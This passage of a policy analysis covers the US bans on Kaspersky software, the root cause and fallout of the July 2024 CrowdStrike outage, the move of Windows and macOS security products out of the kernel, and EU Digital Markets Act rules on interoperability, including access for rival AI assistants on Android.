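On 13 September 2017, about four weeks after FAS closed the Microsoft case, the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to stop using Kaspersky products. Agencies had 30 days to find the products, 60 to plan their removal and 90 to begin it, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Alert* (2017). The law allows such orders against a "reasonably suspected" threat, as the Department of Homeland Security (2017) noted, so the department did not have to prove that anyone had misused the software. In a statement quoted in SlashGear's *DHS Bans Kaspersky On Federal PCs Over Russia Fears*, the department warned that Russia could exploit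 the products' access with or without Kaspersky's collaboration.

The most specific public allegation came from the press. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *BIS Issues First ICTS Ban Prohibiting Sales and Updates to Kaspersky Products* (2024), news outlets reported in 2017 that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to take secret files from a National Security Agency contractor's computer. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether Kaspersky helped. Kaspersky (2017) denied inappropriate ties with any government and called the department's allegations unfounded.

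The Commerce Department went much further in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), signed on 14 June 2024 and published on 24 June. From 20 July, Kaspersky could not make new agreements to supply antivirus or cybersecurity products to anyone in the United States. From 29 September, it could not update the copies already in use, and nobody could resell its software there or build it into another product.

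The Bureau started from Russian law, which obliges companies to cooperate with the security service, the FSB. Kaspersky did much of its development in Russia, where its founder and majority owner lived, and did not dispute that it had to comply with FSB requests. Software with kernel access can inspect the files on a machine, and Kaspersky's cloud service, the Kaspersky Security Network, collects suspicious files and information about the user's device. The Bureau argued that Russia could use this access to spy on Americans or install malware, and could have Kaspersky withhold updates from chosen customers, leaving them open to attack.

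The determination cited no instance of Kaspersky doing any of this. The Bureau also considered the software's effectiveness at catching viruses irrelevant. It answered Kaspersky's arguments in detail only in an appendix, which it withheld to protect confidential business information, so outsiders can follow the general reasoning but can't check how well the Bureau dealt with particular safeguards.

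The ban did not cover training, threat intelligence or consulting if they were purely informational or educational. Those services don't require Kaspersky's software to run on a customer's machine, which suggests that the Bureau objected mainly to the software's access and not to all business with a Russian company.

### What a code review can show

Kaspersky told the Bureau that its staff in Russia could see only aggregated data or data they could not link to a particular person. It also described safeguards against malicious code and proposed changes to its US operations and staffing. The Bureau replied that Kaspersky's leaders could change internal policies at will, and that new staffing would achieve little while employees in Russia could still access the systems.

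Kaspersky had also offered to let outsiders review its source code under its Global Transparency Initiative. A review could find a crude backdoor and establish what kinds of data the program can upload. If reviewers can build the program from the source code and compare it with the copy customers receive, they can also confirm that customers are running the reviewed code.

However, much of what an antivirus product does depends on instructions that arrive after the review. Suppose reviewers examine the program on Monday and find a function that compares files with a list of threat indicators and uploads any match for analysis, which is normal for antivirus software. On Tuesday, the company adds an indicator that matches a phrase common in one defence contractor's documents. The program now collects those documents, although the approved code has not changed. The Bureau raised this possibility,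 noting that Kaspersky's indicators are proprietary and can change daily.

To catch this, reviewers would have to read every new indicator, including any that went to only one customer. Reviewing them before release would leave customers exposed to the newest malware while they waited, and Microsoft counted more than 300,000 new malware samples a day in 2017. Reviewing them after release would avoid the delay and might deter misuse, but it would not recover stolen files.

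A code review also can't reveal that Kaspersky has withheld an update. An auditor would need to compare what different customers received and when. A review also wouldn't stop the company from telling the FSB which machines were running software with a known flaw. Moving the product out of the kernel would limit what it could change on a machine, but it would still receive daily instructions and send data back.

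All antivirus companies, including those in the United States, have much the same powers. The Bureau reasoned that Kaspersky differed in who could compel it to use them, which no evidence about its code could settle. The Bureau's objections suggest that it might have accepted a US business fully separated from Kaspersky's foreign operations, but Kaspersky's proposals did not go that far.

### Equal treatment and vetting

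A right to equal treatment concerns the platform owner's conduct, such as whether Microsoft gives its rivals enough time to test a new version of Windows, while a vetting test checks whether an outsider can safely hold the access at all. Kaspersky could deserve equal treatment from Microsoft and still fail the US government's test. Other antivirus companies had to meet the same six-day deadline that Kaspersky complained about, and the risk from the FSB did not make that deadline any fairer to them.

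Vetting tests differ in what they examine. The 2002 US judgment let Microsoft check whether a company had a genuine business and a history of piracy, but did not mention ownership. Apple's permission for MDM depends on what an app does with the access. The Commerce Department's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2024), a final rule issued that December, instead concerns technology from suppliers that a "foreign adversary" owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Kaspersky was the first company to face a ban under this power, and the department expected the case to be "the first of many", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Issues First-Ever ICTS “Final Determination” Banning Kaspersky Cybersecurity Products*.

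A test based on jurisdiction can prevent harm before anyone has proof of misuse, which matters when misuse would be hard to detect. However, an honest company can fail the test because of where it is based, while a careless domestic one passes. Checking how a company uses its access is fairer to the company, but it works only if someone can observe that use.

It also matters who does the vetting. Apple decided which apps could use MDM while offering its own app, Screen Time, so its rivals had reason to doubt its motives. A government has no competing app to protect, but it may have political motives and keep its evidence secret. AI developers face a similar choice about which evaluators to admit, since a hostile state could try to steal a model through one of them.

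## The CrowdStrike outage and the move out of the Windows kernel

The US government banned Kaspersky because of harm the company might do on purpose. On 19 July 2024, less than a month after the Commerce Department published that ban, the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by accident. Airlines grounded flights, businesses could not take card payments and hospitals cancelled operations (Armangau, 2024, *European Commission denies responsibility for massive Microsoft IT outage*). CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, ran partly in the Windows kernel, and Microsoft soon suggested that the EU was to blame for that.

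### How one file crashed the machines

CrowdStrike updates the Falcon program on a customer's computer, which it calls the sensor, in two ways. New versions of the sensor contain new code, and CrowdStrike puts each one through Microsoft's certification tests. Between versions, it sends out "channel files", which contain patterns of suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. This lets CrowdStrike respond to a new kind of attack without changing any code in the kernel.

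According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the fault behind the outage appeared when the sensor read a new channel file, which is configuration data. The driver had not changed, although Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, blames a faulty driver update, as Sophos did in 2024. The distinction matters because Microsoft's certification tests covered each new sensor with the channel files that existed at the time, not with those that CrowdStrike sent out later. The Commerce Department had pointed to a similar gap at Kaspersky, where a review of the code would not cover the next day's instructions.

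The fault had been in the sensor since February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. It led to the crash in several steps:

1. CrowdStrike's definition of the new feature listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. Testing missed the mismatch. In all 12 automated test cases, and in the first files CrowdStrike sent to customers, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up a 21st value.
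3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a file that required a specific match in the 21st field.
4. CrowdStrike's validation software checked the file against the definition, assumed that the sensor would supply 21 inputs, and approved it.
5. When Windows next notified the sensor of activity of this kind, the sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20. It read past the end of the list, an error known as an out-of-bounds read.
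6. The sensor treated what it found there as a memory address. Microsoft, which examined crash reports from customers, found that the driver did check that the address was not zero. But it was still invalid, and because the driver was in the kernel, Windows stopped the whole machine.

A simple check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one on 25 July. The same mistake in a user-mode program would probably have crashed only that program.

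CrowdStrike also had not staged the release. In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of machines and watches for trouble before moving on to larger groups. CrowdStrike has since started staging channel files, with a waiting period between groups, and lets customers choose when and where to install them. Staging delays protection for the machines that receive an update last, but for a fault like this one the delay could have been short, because the first machines to receive the file would have crashed almost immediately. The kind of misuse the US government feared from Kaspersky is much harder to catch this way, because a machine that is secretly uploading documents seems to work normally.

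### Why recovery took so long

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but that did little for machines that had already crashed. Falcon's driver loads early in start-up, so an affected computer often read the bad file and crashed again before it could download the corrected one. Staff had to start many machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they often had to find its recovery key first.

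By the evening of 29 July, ten days later, the number of Falcon's Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of its level before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery. Microsoft has since developed quick machine recovery, which is meant to deliver a fix to a Windows computer that cannot start. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* reports that the general release gave administrators full control over the feature.

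A security company can also reduce the risk without leaving the kernel entirely. Microsoft recommends keeping only a small component there to collect data and block actions, and moving more complicated work, such as interpreting update files, into user mode. CrowdStrike's interpreter ran in the kernel. If it had run in user mode, CrowdStrike could still have monitored the system through its kernel driver and probably would have avoided the crash.

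### The argument over blame

A few days after the outage, a Microsoft spokesperson suggested to American journalists that the company's 2009 agreement with the European Commission was partly to blame. It gave security companies "the same level of access to Windows that Microsoft gets", the spokesperson said, so Microsoft could not close Windows as Apple had closed macOS. The argument has four premises, most of them unstated:

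- The machines crashed because CrowdStrike's code was in the kernel.
- If Microsoft had closed the kernel to outside companies, the crash would not have happened.
- The 2009 undertaking prevented Microsoft from closing it.
- Microsoft would otherwise have done so.

The first is correct but incomplete. CrowdStrike made the programming error, but the error stopped whole computers because its software ran in the kernel.

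The second is probably right too, although the comparison with Apple is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Armangau attributed Apple's escape to its closed ecosystem, but CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* gives the simpler explanation that computers running macOS or Linux do not use that channel file. Linux machines also kept running, even though Linux lets outside companies put code in its kernel. Macs therefore did not need a closed kernel to escape the 19 July outage, although one would have protected them from this kind of crash.

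The argument's claim about the undertaking is flawed. Paragraph 42 covers only the APIs that Microsoft's own security products call. Microsoft acknowledged after the outage that it, like CrowdStrike, used kernel drivers for security. It therefore had to offer rivals the same kernel interfaces, but only until it moved its own products out of the kernel. After December 2019, it could also have ended the undertaking with a year's notice.

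In Microsoft's defence, this would have been slow and expensive, because Microsoft would have had to rebuild Defender and replace the interfaces that other companies relied on. General competition law would have applied with or without the undertaking, so Microsoft might have had to prove that security justified closing the kernel.

It is unclear whether Microsoft wanted to close the kernel. The week after the outage, Microsoft described Windows as an "open and flexible platform" and explained why security companies use kernel drivers. Openness has commercial advantages, since many large customers choose their own security products. The spokesperson's remark is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft would have closed the kernel years earlier if the EU had let it.

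The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson told Armangau that Microsoft was free to decide on its business model and had to adapt its security to new threats "in line with EU competition law". The spokesperson added that Microsoft had never raised security concerns with the Commission, before or after the incident, and that the outage was not limited to the EU.

This reply is closer to the text of the undertaking than Microsoft's claim is, but it makes the choice sound easier than it was. Changes to Windows had to be "in line with EU competition law", and in 2006 the Commission had refused to approve Vista's security changes in advance, so Microsoft could have redesigned Windows and still faced an investigation. The two sides had discussed Vista's security for months, so "never" presumably refers to concerns about the 2009 undertaking. If so, Microsoft had not asked the Commission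 to change the arrangement it later blamed. The geographical point is weak, because Microsoft would have had good reason to avoid maintaining a separate kernel for Europe.

The undertaking probably made it harder for Microsoft to exclude rivals from the kernel while Defender stayed there, as intended. But it did not require Microsoft to keep anyone's driver in the kernel permanently.

### The Windows endpoint security platform

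In September 2024, Microsoft met security companies and government officials to discuss how to prevent another outage. Sophos, which took part, called the meeting an early discussion and not a policy session. Participants talked about, among other things, how Windows could reduce the need for kernel drivers. This led to the Windows endpoint security platform, the set of user-mode APIs that Microsoft released in November 2026.

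Microsoft first offered the Windows security platform as a private preview in July 2025 to members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its programme for antivirus companies. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025) named CrowdStrike, Bitdefender, ESET, SentinelOne, Sophos, Trellix, Trend Micro and WithSecure among the members.

Security companies traditionally write their own drivers to watch for events in the kernel, but on the new platform Microsoft writes that part. A security product running in user mode specifies which events to report and which actions to block, and Windows does the filtering, notification and enforcement. According to Microsoft, the first release covers files, processes, the registry and the Object Manager, which tracks resources that Windows programs use.

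If CrowdStrike's interpreter had run in user mode on this platform in July 2024, it would still have received the bad file and looked for a 21st value that did not exist. Windows would have shut down the interpreter's process and kept running. The computer might have lost some of its protection until CrowdStrike sent a new file, which is dangerous if an attacker notices, but it could have downloaded that file without anyone visiting the machine.

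Even on the platform, a security product could work exactly as programmed and still block the wrong thing. In 2010, a McAfee update wrongly flagged an essential Windows file as a virus, and many Windows XP machines stopped working properly. A user-mode product that can block processes could make the same mistake. Microsoft has included recovery mechanisms for when a security product or one of its rules causes a problem during start-up, and how well they work will matter as much as where the code runs.

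Microsoft also now requires the companies in its programme to test how they would respond to an incident and to release updates gradually, as SecurityWeek's *Microsoft to Preview New Windows Endpoint Security Platform After CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reported. Gradual release addresses the July 2024 failure more directly than the new APIs do, if the rule covers data files as well as new program versions. It also helps with products that stay in the kernel.

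Microsoft has some power to enforce these duties, because programme members get access to Windows features that antivirus products need, including early loading and protected processes. It also competes with the companies it would police.

### Where the move stands

By late 2026, the security industry had started to reduce its use of the kernel but had not left it. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November, and Microsoft published dates for the first products to use it:

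| Company | Product | Planned availability |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Antivirus Free | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos | Sophos Endpoint | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| ESET | ESET Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
| Microsoft | Defender | First quarter of 2027, in preview |
| SentinelOne | Singularity | First half of 2027 |
| Trellix | Trellix EDRF | First half of 2027 |
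| TrendAI | TrendAI Vision One | First half of 2027 |

Cimpanu counts eight vendors, including Microsoft, and describes the transition as partial. Bitdefender is starting with its free antivirus and expects to offer the platform more widely in early 2027. It calls the platform "an alternate foundation outside the kernel", while CrowdStrike intends to add it to its existing kernel protection. A product that supports the platform may therefore still have a driver in the kernel, with much the same potential to crash the machine.

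### What security companies fear losing

ThreatDown's *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel* warned that less kernel access could make it harder for security companies to protect their customers. Part of the worry is that they would see less of what happens on a computer. A company with its own driver can choose what to collect from the many events Windows exposes to drivers, but on the new platform it depends on Microsoft to supply the right events in enough detail. Two of the five kernel drivers Sophos described in 2024 handle network traffic, which Microsoft's list of areas for the first release does not mention, though the list may be incomplete.

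Start-up is a particular problem. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* maintains that protecting a computer early in start-up requires kernel access. Windows might enforce some of a security product's rules during that period. That could stop a known threat, but the security company could not run its own code to investigate something unexpected.

CrowdStrike says it has replaced older methods as Windows has added better ones, and that it will move a component to user mode once it can be reasonably sure the component will be reliable and secure there. But in its report on the outage, CrowdStrike also wrote that "significant work remains" before Windows can support a strong security product with no kernel driver. That judgement applies to Windows as it was in August 2024, before Microsoft had released even a preview of the new platform.

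Tamper resistance may be the hardest property to replace. Microsoft offers protected processes, which are harder for an attacker to shut down, and enclaves, which use the processor's virtualisation features to isolate sensitive code from the rest of the system. But a malicious kernel driver can terminate a protected process, and attackers often get into the kernel by installing a legitimate driver with a known flaw. Moving security products out of the kernel would not prevent this, so Microsoft also has to stop dangerous drivers from loading. It already keeps a blocklist of vulnerable drivers, which is on by default in Windows 11.

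Speed seems a smaller obstacle for most purposes, though heavy network traffic may be an exception. Microsoft thinks security companies could do much of their data collection and analysis efficiently outside the kernel. Sophos's main driver already waits for a service outside the kernel before it allows certain actions.

Security companies also have a commercial interest in this argument. Writing a reliable kernel driver takes years of expertise, and Microsoft's APIs could spare a new competitor much of that work. A Microsoft executive told CRN that the change might create opportunities for newcomers. Established companies may not welcome that. But their concerns about system start-up and tampering follow from how Windows works, and the first products on the platform are too new to show how much protection, if any, customers would lose without a driver.

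### Whether Defender will follow the same rules

If Microsoft moved its rivals out of the kernel but left Defender there, it would give its own product the kind of advantage that paragraph 42 is meant to prevent. According to Cimpanu, Microsoft involved the major security companies in designing the platform partly to avoid accusations of favouring Defender. A Microsoft executive told CRN that the company would continue to invest in Defender, but described feeling "very agnostic" about which product customers chose.

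Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release products on the platform before Defender reached even a preview, which gives rivals some reassurance that Microsoft was not keeping the new interfaces to itself. For parity, it matters more whether Defender will keep its kernel drivers after adopting the platform, as CrowdStrike intends to do with Falcon, and Defender's preview date does not settle that.

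The question is not urgent while outside companies can still load their own drivers, but it would become urgent if Microsoft decided to close the kernel to them. If the undertaking is still in force, paragraph 42 would then require Microsoft to withdraw Defender from the kernel too, or keep offering rivals the interfaces that Defender calls there. Microsoft could still gain an advantage, because it writes the kernel side of the new platform and could design that code around Defender's needs. Consulting rivals during the design makes this less likely but does not entitle them to a particular feature.

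### Who pays for the outage

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at roughly $500 million. Its lawyers threatened both CrowdStrike and Microsoft with legal action in the summer of 2024. That October, Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court but did not sue Microsoft.

Delta alleged that CrowdStrike had failed to carry out basic tests and that the faulty file reached Delta's computers even though the airline had turned off automatic updates. A customer that lets a security company into the kernel, or gives any other tool privileged access, may not have agreed to every change the tool's maker later introduces without asking.

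CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract with Delta capped its liability in the "single-digit millions" of dollars. If the cap holds, CrowdStrike would owe at most about 2% of what Delta says it lost. CrowdStrike also blamed Delta for its slow recovery, since other airlines had resumed normal service sooner.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed most of Delta's case against CrowdStrike to proceed. Delta could pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass, and a narrowed fraud claim that CrowdStrike had falsely promised not to create an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's systems. The judge noted Delta's allegation that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error.

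The gross negligence claim is especially important because Georgia courts generally do not let a company use a contract to escape liability for it. Delta would have to show more than an ordinary mistake. CrowdStrike can cite its validation software, its stress tests and the earlier files that had worked without trouble, while Delta can argue that a staged release would have limited the damage whatever caused the fault. The May 2025 ruling decided only that Delta's allegations were enough for the case to continue, not whether they were true or how much CrowdStrike might owe. CrowdStrike's lawyer predicted that Delta would either lose or recover no more than single-digit millions of dollars.

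Microsoft denied responsibility for Delta's losses. In August 2024, its lawyers wrote that Delta had repeatedly turned down free help, and suggested that the airline had recovered slowly because it had not modernised its systems. Delta disputed this and said it had invested billions of dollars in technology. iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reported that the US government has since closed a separate investigation into Delta's own part in the disruption.

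The outage still hurt Microsoft's reputation. Armangau's headline called it a "massive Microsoft IT outage", although the faulty file and the driver that read it were both CrowdStrike's. A platform owner therefore has a legitimate reason to want control over outside code, even if it never has to compensate anyone for that code's failures. Microsoft's control was incomplete in this case, since it had certified the driver without testing the file that later crashed it.

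Insurers covered some of the customers' losses. United Airlines says seven of its insurers paid their shares of its claim for the outage, and it is suing an eighth, Homesite, for refusing to pay $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026).

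## Apple's controlled interfaces and the EU Digital Markets Act

Apple began moving security companies' software out of the macOS kernel in 2019, five years before the CrowdStrike outage led Microsoft to plan a similar change for Windows. The move made Macs less likely to crash and gave Apple more control over which security tools could work on them. On the iPhone, the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) has restricted Apple's control since March 2024. It requires the largest platform owners to share features that their own products use, and Apple is challenging that requirement in court.

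### Endpoint Security on the Mac

Security products for the Mac used to rely on kernel extensions, which are much like Windows kernel drivers. In a 2020 talk for developers, Apple warned that even minor bugs in these extensions often crashed the whole machine, and that the extensions were hard to maintain because the kernel's interfaces changed frequently. Apple's replacement, Endpoint Security, is an API that lets a security product do much of the same work from an ordinary application. Apple's code watches for events and passes them to the product. At the time of the talk, the framework covered about 100 types of event, such as a program starting or the Mac mounting a disk.

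macOS notifies the product of some events after they happen. For others, it sends an authorisation request and holds up the action until the product allows or refuses it. As with Sophos's driver on Windows, a product needs these requests to stop ransomware in time.

According to the security company Elastic, a product can block actions such as running a program and opening or renaming a file. Apple's documentation adds others, including loading a kernel extension. Some events come only as notifications, so a product can see them but not block them.

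To use the framework, a product needs an entitlement, a permission that Apple grants to a particular developer. Huntress, another security company, explains that applicants must have an Apple developer ID, which ties the software to its maker, although a malicious developer could also have one. The user must also give the product access to the whole disk. Sample code in *Apple Endpoint Security Framework* shows that macOS rejects a product that lacks either permission. A company that Apple refuses therefore cannot use the framework, even if its customers consent.

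Since the change, security companies no longer have to keep a kernel extension working as Apple changes the kernel, but they depend on Apple to decide what they can see and block. In macOS 26.4, Apple added seven undocumented event types labelled only as "reserved", according to Phorion's *Reverse Engineering macOS 26.4's Undocumented Socket Bind Events*. Outside researchers worked out that two of them reported network connections, one as a notification and one as an authorisation request. Apple may not have finished them, but security companies still had to choose between waiting for Apple and building on an undocumented interface.

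### What Article 6(7) requires

The DMA applies only to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated because large numbers of businesses reach consumers through their platforms. In July 2026 they were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, according to FSFE's *Legal Corner* (2026). FSFE, a charity that campaigns for free software, has intervened in court against Apple.

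The Act's duties apply only to designated products. Apple's designated operating systems are iOS and iPadOS, not macOS, so Article 6(7) gives nobody a right to the Endpoint Security entitlement on macOS. Microsoft's designation covers Windows, so a security company that wants an interface Defender uses could probably rely on Article 6(7) as well as on the 2009 undertaking. Article 6(7) would be the more lasting basis, because Microsoft can end the undertaking with a year's notice.

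The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025) restates Article 6(7) as requiring a gatekeeper to give outsiders free and effective interoperability with the same features that its own services or hardware have. This is access parity, as in paragraph 42 of Microsoft's undertaking, but it extends well beyond security products and covers features available to the gatekeeper's services even if those services don't use them. When Microsoft's antivirus product stops calling interface B, rivals lose their right to B under paragraph 42, but under Article 6(7) they would keep it for as long as Microsoft's own services could still use B.

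The gatekeeper may restrict access to protect the integrity of its operating system, hardware or software features. Any restriction must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the gatekeeper must justify it.

How far Apple can restrict access depends largely on what "integrity" means. *Keeping the Gate* (Wolters Kluwer, 2026) quotes the Commission's reasoning on Apple, which distinguished integrity from security and privacy. The Commission noted that EU legislators had considered and rejected cyber security and data protection as further grounds for restricting access. It also reasoned that a gatekeeper could not restrict outsiders just because it did not trust them, since nobody else could verify that judgement.

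The Commission relies on users' consent and on other laws, including the GDPR, to protect privacy. But privacy is hard to separate from security in practice. An app that uses a shared feature to copy someone's messages may leave the operating system working perfectly, but the victim would still call that a security failure. A regulator can use the GDPR to punish the app's maker afterwards, while a platform owner can prevent the theft by refusing access.

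### The 2025 decisions on Apple

On 19 March 2025, the Commission adopted two "specification decisions" detailing what Apple must do to comply with Article 6(7). They are binding but impose no fines, because they define Apple's duty rather than punish a breach.

The first decision covers nine iOS features for devices such as watches and headphones. For example, an Apple Watch could show pictures from iPhone notifications and let its owner choose which apps sent notifications to it, while other companies' watches could not. Apple also has to let other devices obtain the Wi-Fi networks and passwords saved on an iPhone, under the same user controls it applies to its own devices. Most of the deadlines fall between the end of 2025 and the end of 2026, and the last is in June 2027.

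The second decision matters more for outside safety tools, because it governs how Apple handles requests for other features of iOS and iPadOS. Apple had been assessing requests case by case, and developers could not see beforehand which features they might ask for. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* describes the new procedure:

- Developers can ask how a feature reserved for Apple's own products works, so that they know what to request.
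- Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible and 40 to produce a project plan. It must release the result within 24 months at most.
- If Apple rejects a request, it must give reasons to the developer and the Commission. The developer can ask an internal board to review the decision, then take the dispute to an independent conciliator, whose recommendation binds the parties only if both accept it.
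- Apple must keep what it learns from requests away from the teams that build its competing products.
- If Apple withdraws an interface, it must give notice and support it for at least three more major releases.

The last of these covers something missing from Microsoft's undertaking. Two years is still a long wait for a security company facing a new kind of attack, and McAfee complained in 2006 about much shorter delays. FSFE reports that developers still face uncertainty, delays and refusals.

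### Apple's objections and court cases

Apple said the decisions were bad for its products and users, and objected in particular to sharing notifications and Wi-Fi details, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'* (2025). Notifications often contain private messages, and a list of saved networks can reveal where someone lives, works and travels. Apple's worry is reasonable, but its own watch receives the same information, so it must be objecting to other companies receiving it. This resembles the argument from trust that the Commission rejected.

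Apple has also argued in court that the DMA conflicts with its rights under EU law and with protecting security and privacy. The Commission replied that the DMA does not require lower privacy or security standards (Gallagher, 2025, *Apple goes on the legal offensive against EU Digital Markets Act*). The Commission has also denied that its measures would let developers copy Apple's technology or see its source code (Kirkwood, 2026, *Civil Society Role Grows in EU’s DMA Case Against Apple*).

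The EU's General Court dismissed Apple's first set of cases on 8 July 2026. Apple had challenged its designation as a gatekeeper and, in the same case, the lawfulness of Article 6(7). The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) explains that the General Court upheld the designation but ruled the challenge to Article 6(7) inadmissible because the designation did not depend on that provision. The court therefore left Apple bound by Article 6(7) without deciding whether the provision is lawful.

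That question could come up again in two separate cases where Apple is challenging the March 2025 decisions themselves. Apple argues that the Commission exceeded its powers and that the duty breaches the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, according to MLex's *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA* (2025).

The rules can also lead a platform owner to withhold a feature from all EU users. According to MacRumors (2026), Apple decided to launch iOS 27 in the EU without its new Siri AI because of the DMA's interoperability rules.

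### Rival AI services on Android

The Commission opened similar proceedings on Android in January 2026. Google's AI assistant, Gemini, could wake to a spoken phrase, read information from other apps and carry out tasks in them, while rival assistants had little of this access. The Commission adopted its final decision on 16 July 2026. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must open 11 features to rivals free of charge, most of them by August 2027.

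Google may require certification before it gives access to five of these features. They include screen automation, in which an assistant operates other apps in a hidden window, and access to the data that apps store on the device. Google must publish objective and non-discriminatory conditions by 1 May 2027, after consulting outsiders and the Commission on a draft. Independent bodies will help certify applicants, who are entitled to an answer within four weeks.

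Wolters Kluwer sees this as a retreat from the Apple decision, in which the Commission said that a gatekeeper could not choose who benefits from Article 6(7). Google approves the certification bodies, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of severe and immediate harm to users. Some of the conditions are hard to test, such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks".

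The change is easier to defend than Wolters Kluwer acknowledges. An assistant that can open a shopping app and place an order, or send an email in its user's name, can do far more damage than a pair of headphones, so checking it before granting access seems sensible. Giving Google so much influence over the checks seems harder to justify, because it competes with the companies applying.

*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, called the April draft well targeted. But Apple, which had an interest in the precedent, argued in its submission that the Commission was wrongly extending access beyond a gatekeeper's own uses of a feature. Google, for example, lets Gemini read the screen to help the user, but an outside safety tool might want the same view to check what Gemini is doing. If parity covered only Google's own uses, the safety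 tool would have no claim to that access. The Commission's decision on Apple suggests that parity extends further, since it rejected limits on use cases.

According to Digital Policy Alert, Google asked the General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the Android decision in full or in part. Google's publicly reported privacy objection, described in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026), concerned a separate decision on sharing search data. Filing a case does not in itself suspend the Android decision, so Google still has to prepare for the 2027 deadlines.

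### The Android Auto judgment

Ordinary competition law can also require access, including from companies that are not gatekeepers. The leading case is *Alphabet and Others v AGCM*, which the EU Court of Justice decided on 25 February 2025. It concerned Android Auto, which lets drivers use phone apps on a car's screen.

In 2018, the energy company Enel X asked Google to make its app for finding and booking electric-car chargers work with Android Auto. Google refused, citing security and the effort of building a new template, the software framework that a type of app needs to run on Android Auto. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million, and an Italian court hearing Google's appeal asked the EU's Court of Justice how the law applied.

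The Court held that a dominant company's refusal to give access can be abusive even if the outsider could survive without it. Enel X's app already worked on phones, but it was enough that Android Auto would make the app more attractive, provided that Google had not built the platform solely for its own business and that the refusal could harm competition. Google had already opened Android Auto to other companies' apps. The Commission's 2026 guidelines on abuse of dominance also distinguish between what a company builds for itself and what it builds for others.

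A dominant company can justify refusing access that is technically impossible or would compromise the integrity of the platform or the security of its use. The lack of a template is not a sufficient reason to refuse, because the company must build one within a reasonable time, though it can ask for an appropriate payment. "Security of its use" is broader than the Commission's reading of "integrity" in the DMA, so a company might be able to justify a refusal under competition law that it could not justify under Article 6(7).

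The judgment might help a security company that Apple refused an Endpoint Security entitlement, since Apple built that framework for outside developers. But the company would first have to show that Apple was dominant. That would be difficult if the market included Windows computers, and easier if an authority defined it as narrowly as Russia's competition authority did in the parental-control dispute.

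### Who must prove what

Suppose a company makes an AI service that scans the messages on a phone and warns the user about scams. The company asks the operating system's owner for the access to app data on the device that the owner's own assistant already has. The owner refuses, saying that a careless company could leak private messages.

| Rule | What the outside company, or an authority, must show | What the platform owner must show |
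|---|---|---|
| No access law, only the owner's permission scheme | Whatever the owner asks for | Nothing |
| Paragraph 42 of the 2009 undertaking (Windows only) | Microsoft's own security products call the interface | Open publication would create a security risk, which allows a restricted licence but not a refusal |
| Competition law after the Android Auto judgment | The owner is dominant, built the platform for others too, and could harm competition by refusing | Access would compromise the platform's integrity or the security of its use, or is technically impossible |
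| Article 6(7) | The operating system is designated, and the owner's services have the feature | The restriction protects integrity and is strictly necessary and proportionate |
| Article 6(7), for the five restricted Android features | The service also meets the certification conditions | The conditions are objective and non-discriminatory |

The owner's objection is weakest under the ordinary version of Article 6(7). A leak of messages would not stop the operating system from working, and the owner could ask the user for consent instead of refusing. The owner has a better argument under competition law, but would need evidence about this service, not just a general fear of careless companies. On Android, access to stored app data is one of the five restricted features, so the scam detector's maker would have to prove itself first. The same request could fail on Android and succeed on another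 designated system, even though Article 6(7) covers both.

### Whether these rules reach AI models

Article 6(7) covers the features of designated operating systems and virtual assistants. An AI model is neither, so the article does not give anyone access to an AI developer's model as such. Google is a gatekeeper for services including Android and Search, but not for its Gemini models. No company that only develops AI was a gatekeeper in July 2026.

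The Commission reviewed the DMA in April 2026 and decided it was too early to amend the law. It can still act when a company builds AI into a designated service, or when an AI product fits an existing category such as virtual assistants, according to Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*. An AI developer's assistant could therefore come under Article 6(7) if the Commission designated it. Outsiders could then claim access to the features that the assistant shares with the developer's other services, but this would not by itself give them a right to examine the model's weights or activations.

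The Android decision is the closest parallel to access to AI platforms. It requires Google to let other companies' services use Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone, on the same terms as Google's own services. Those services get black-box access, meaning they can send the model text and use its answer.

Competition law has no list of designated products, so it could in principle apply to a dominant AI developer. But a developer builds access to its model's internals mainly for its own staff, so evaluators would normally face the stricter test, which few of them could meet. They have to rely instead on the AI Act, which regulates AI models directly, or on the access developers agree to give them.

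## What outside evaluators of AI models can see

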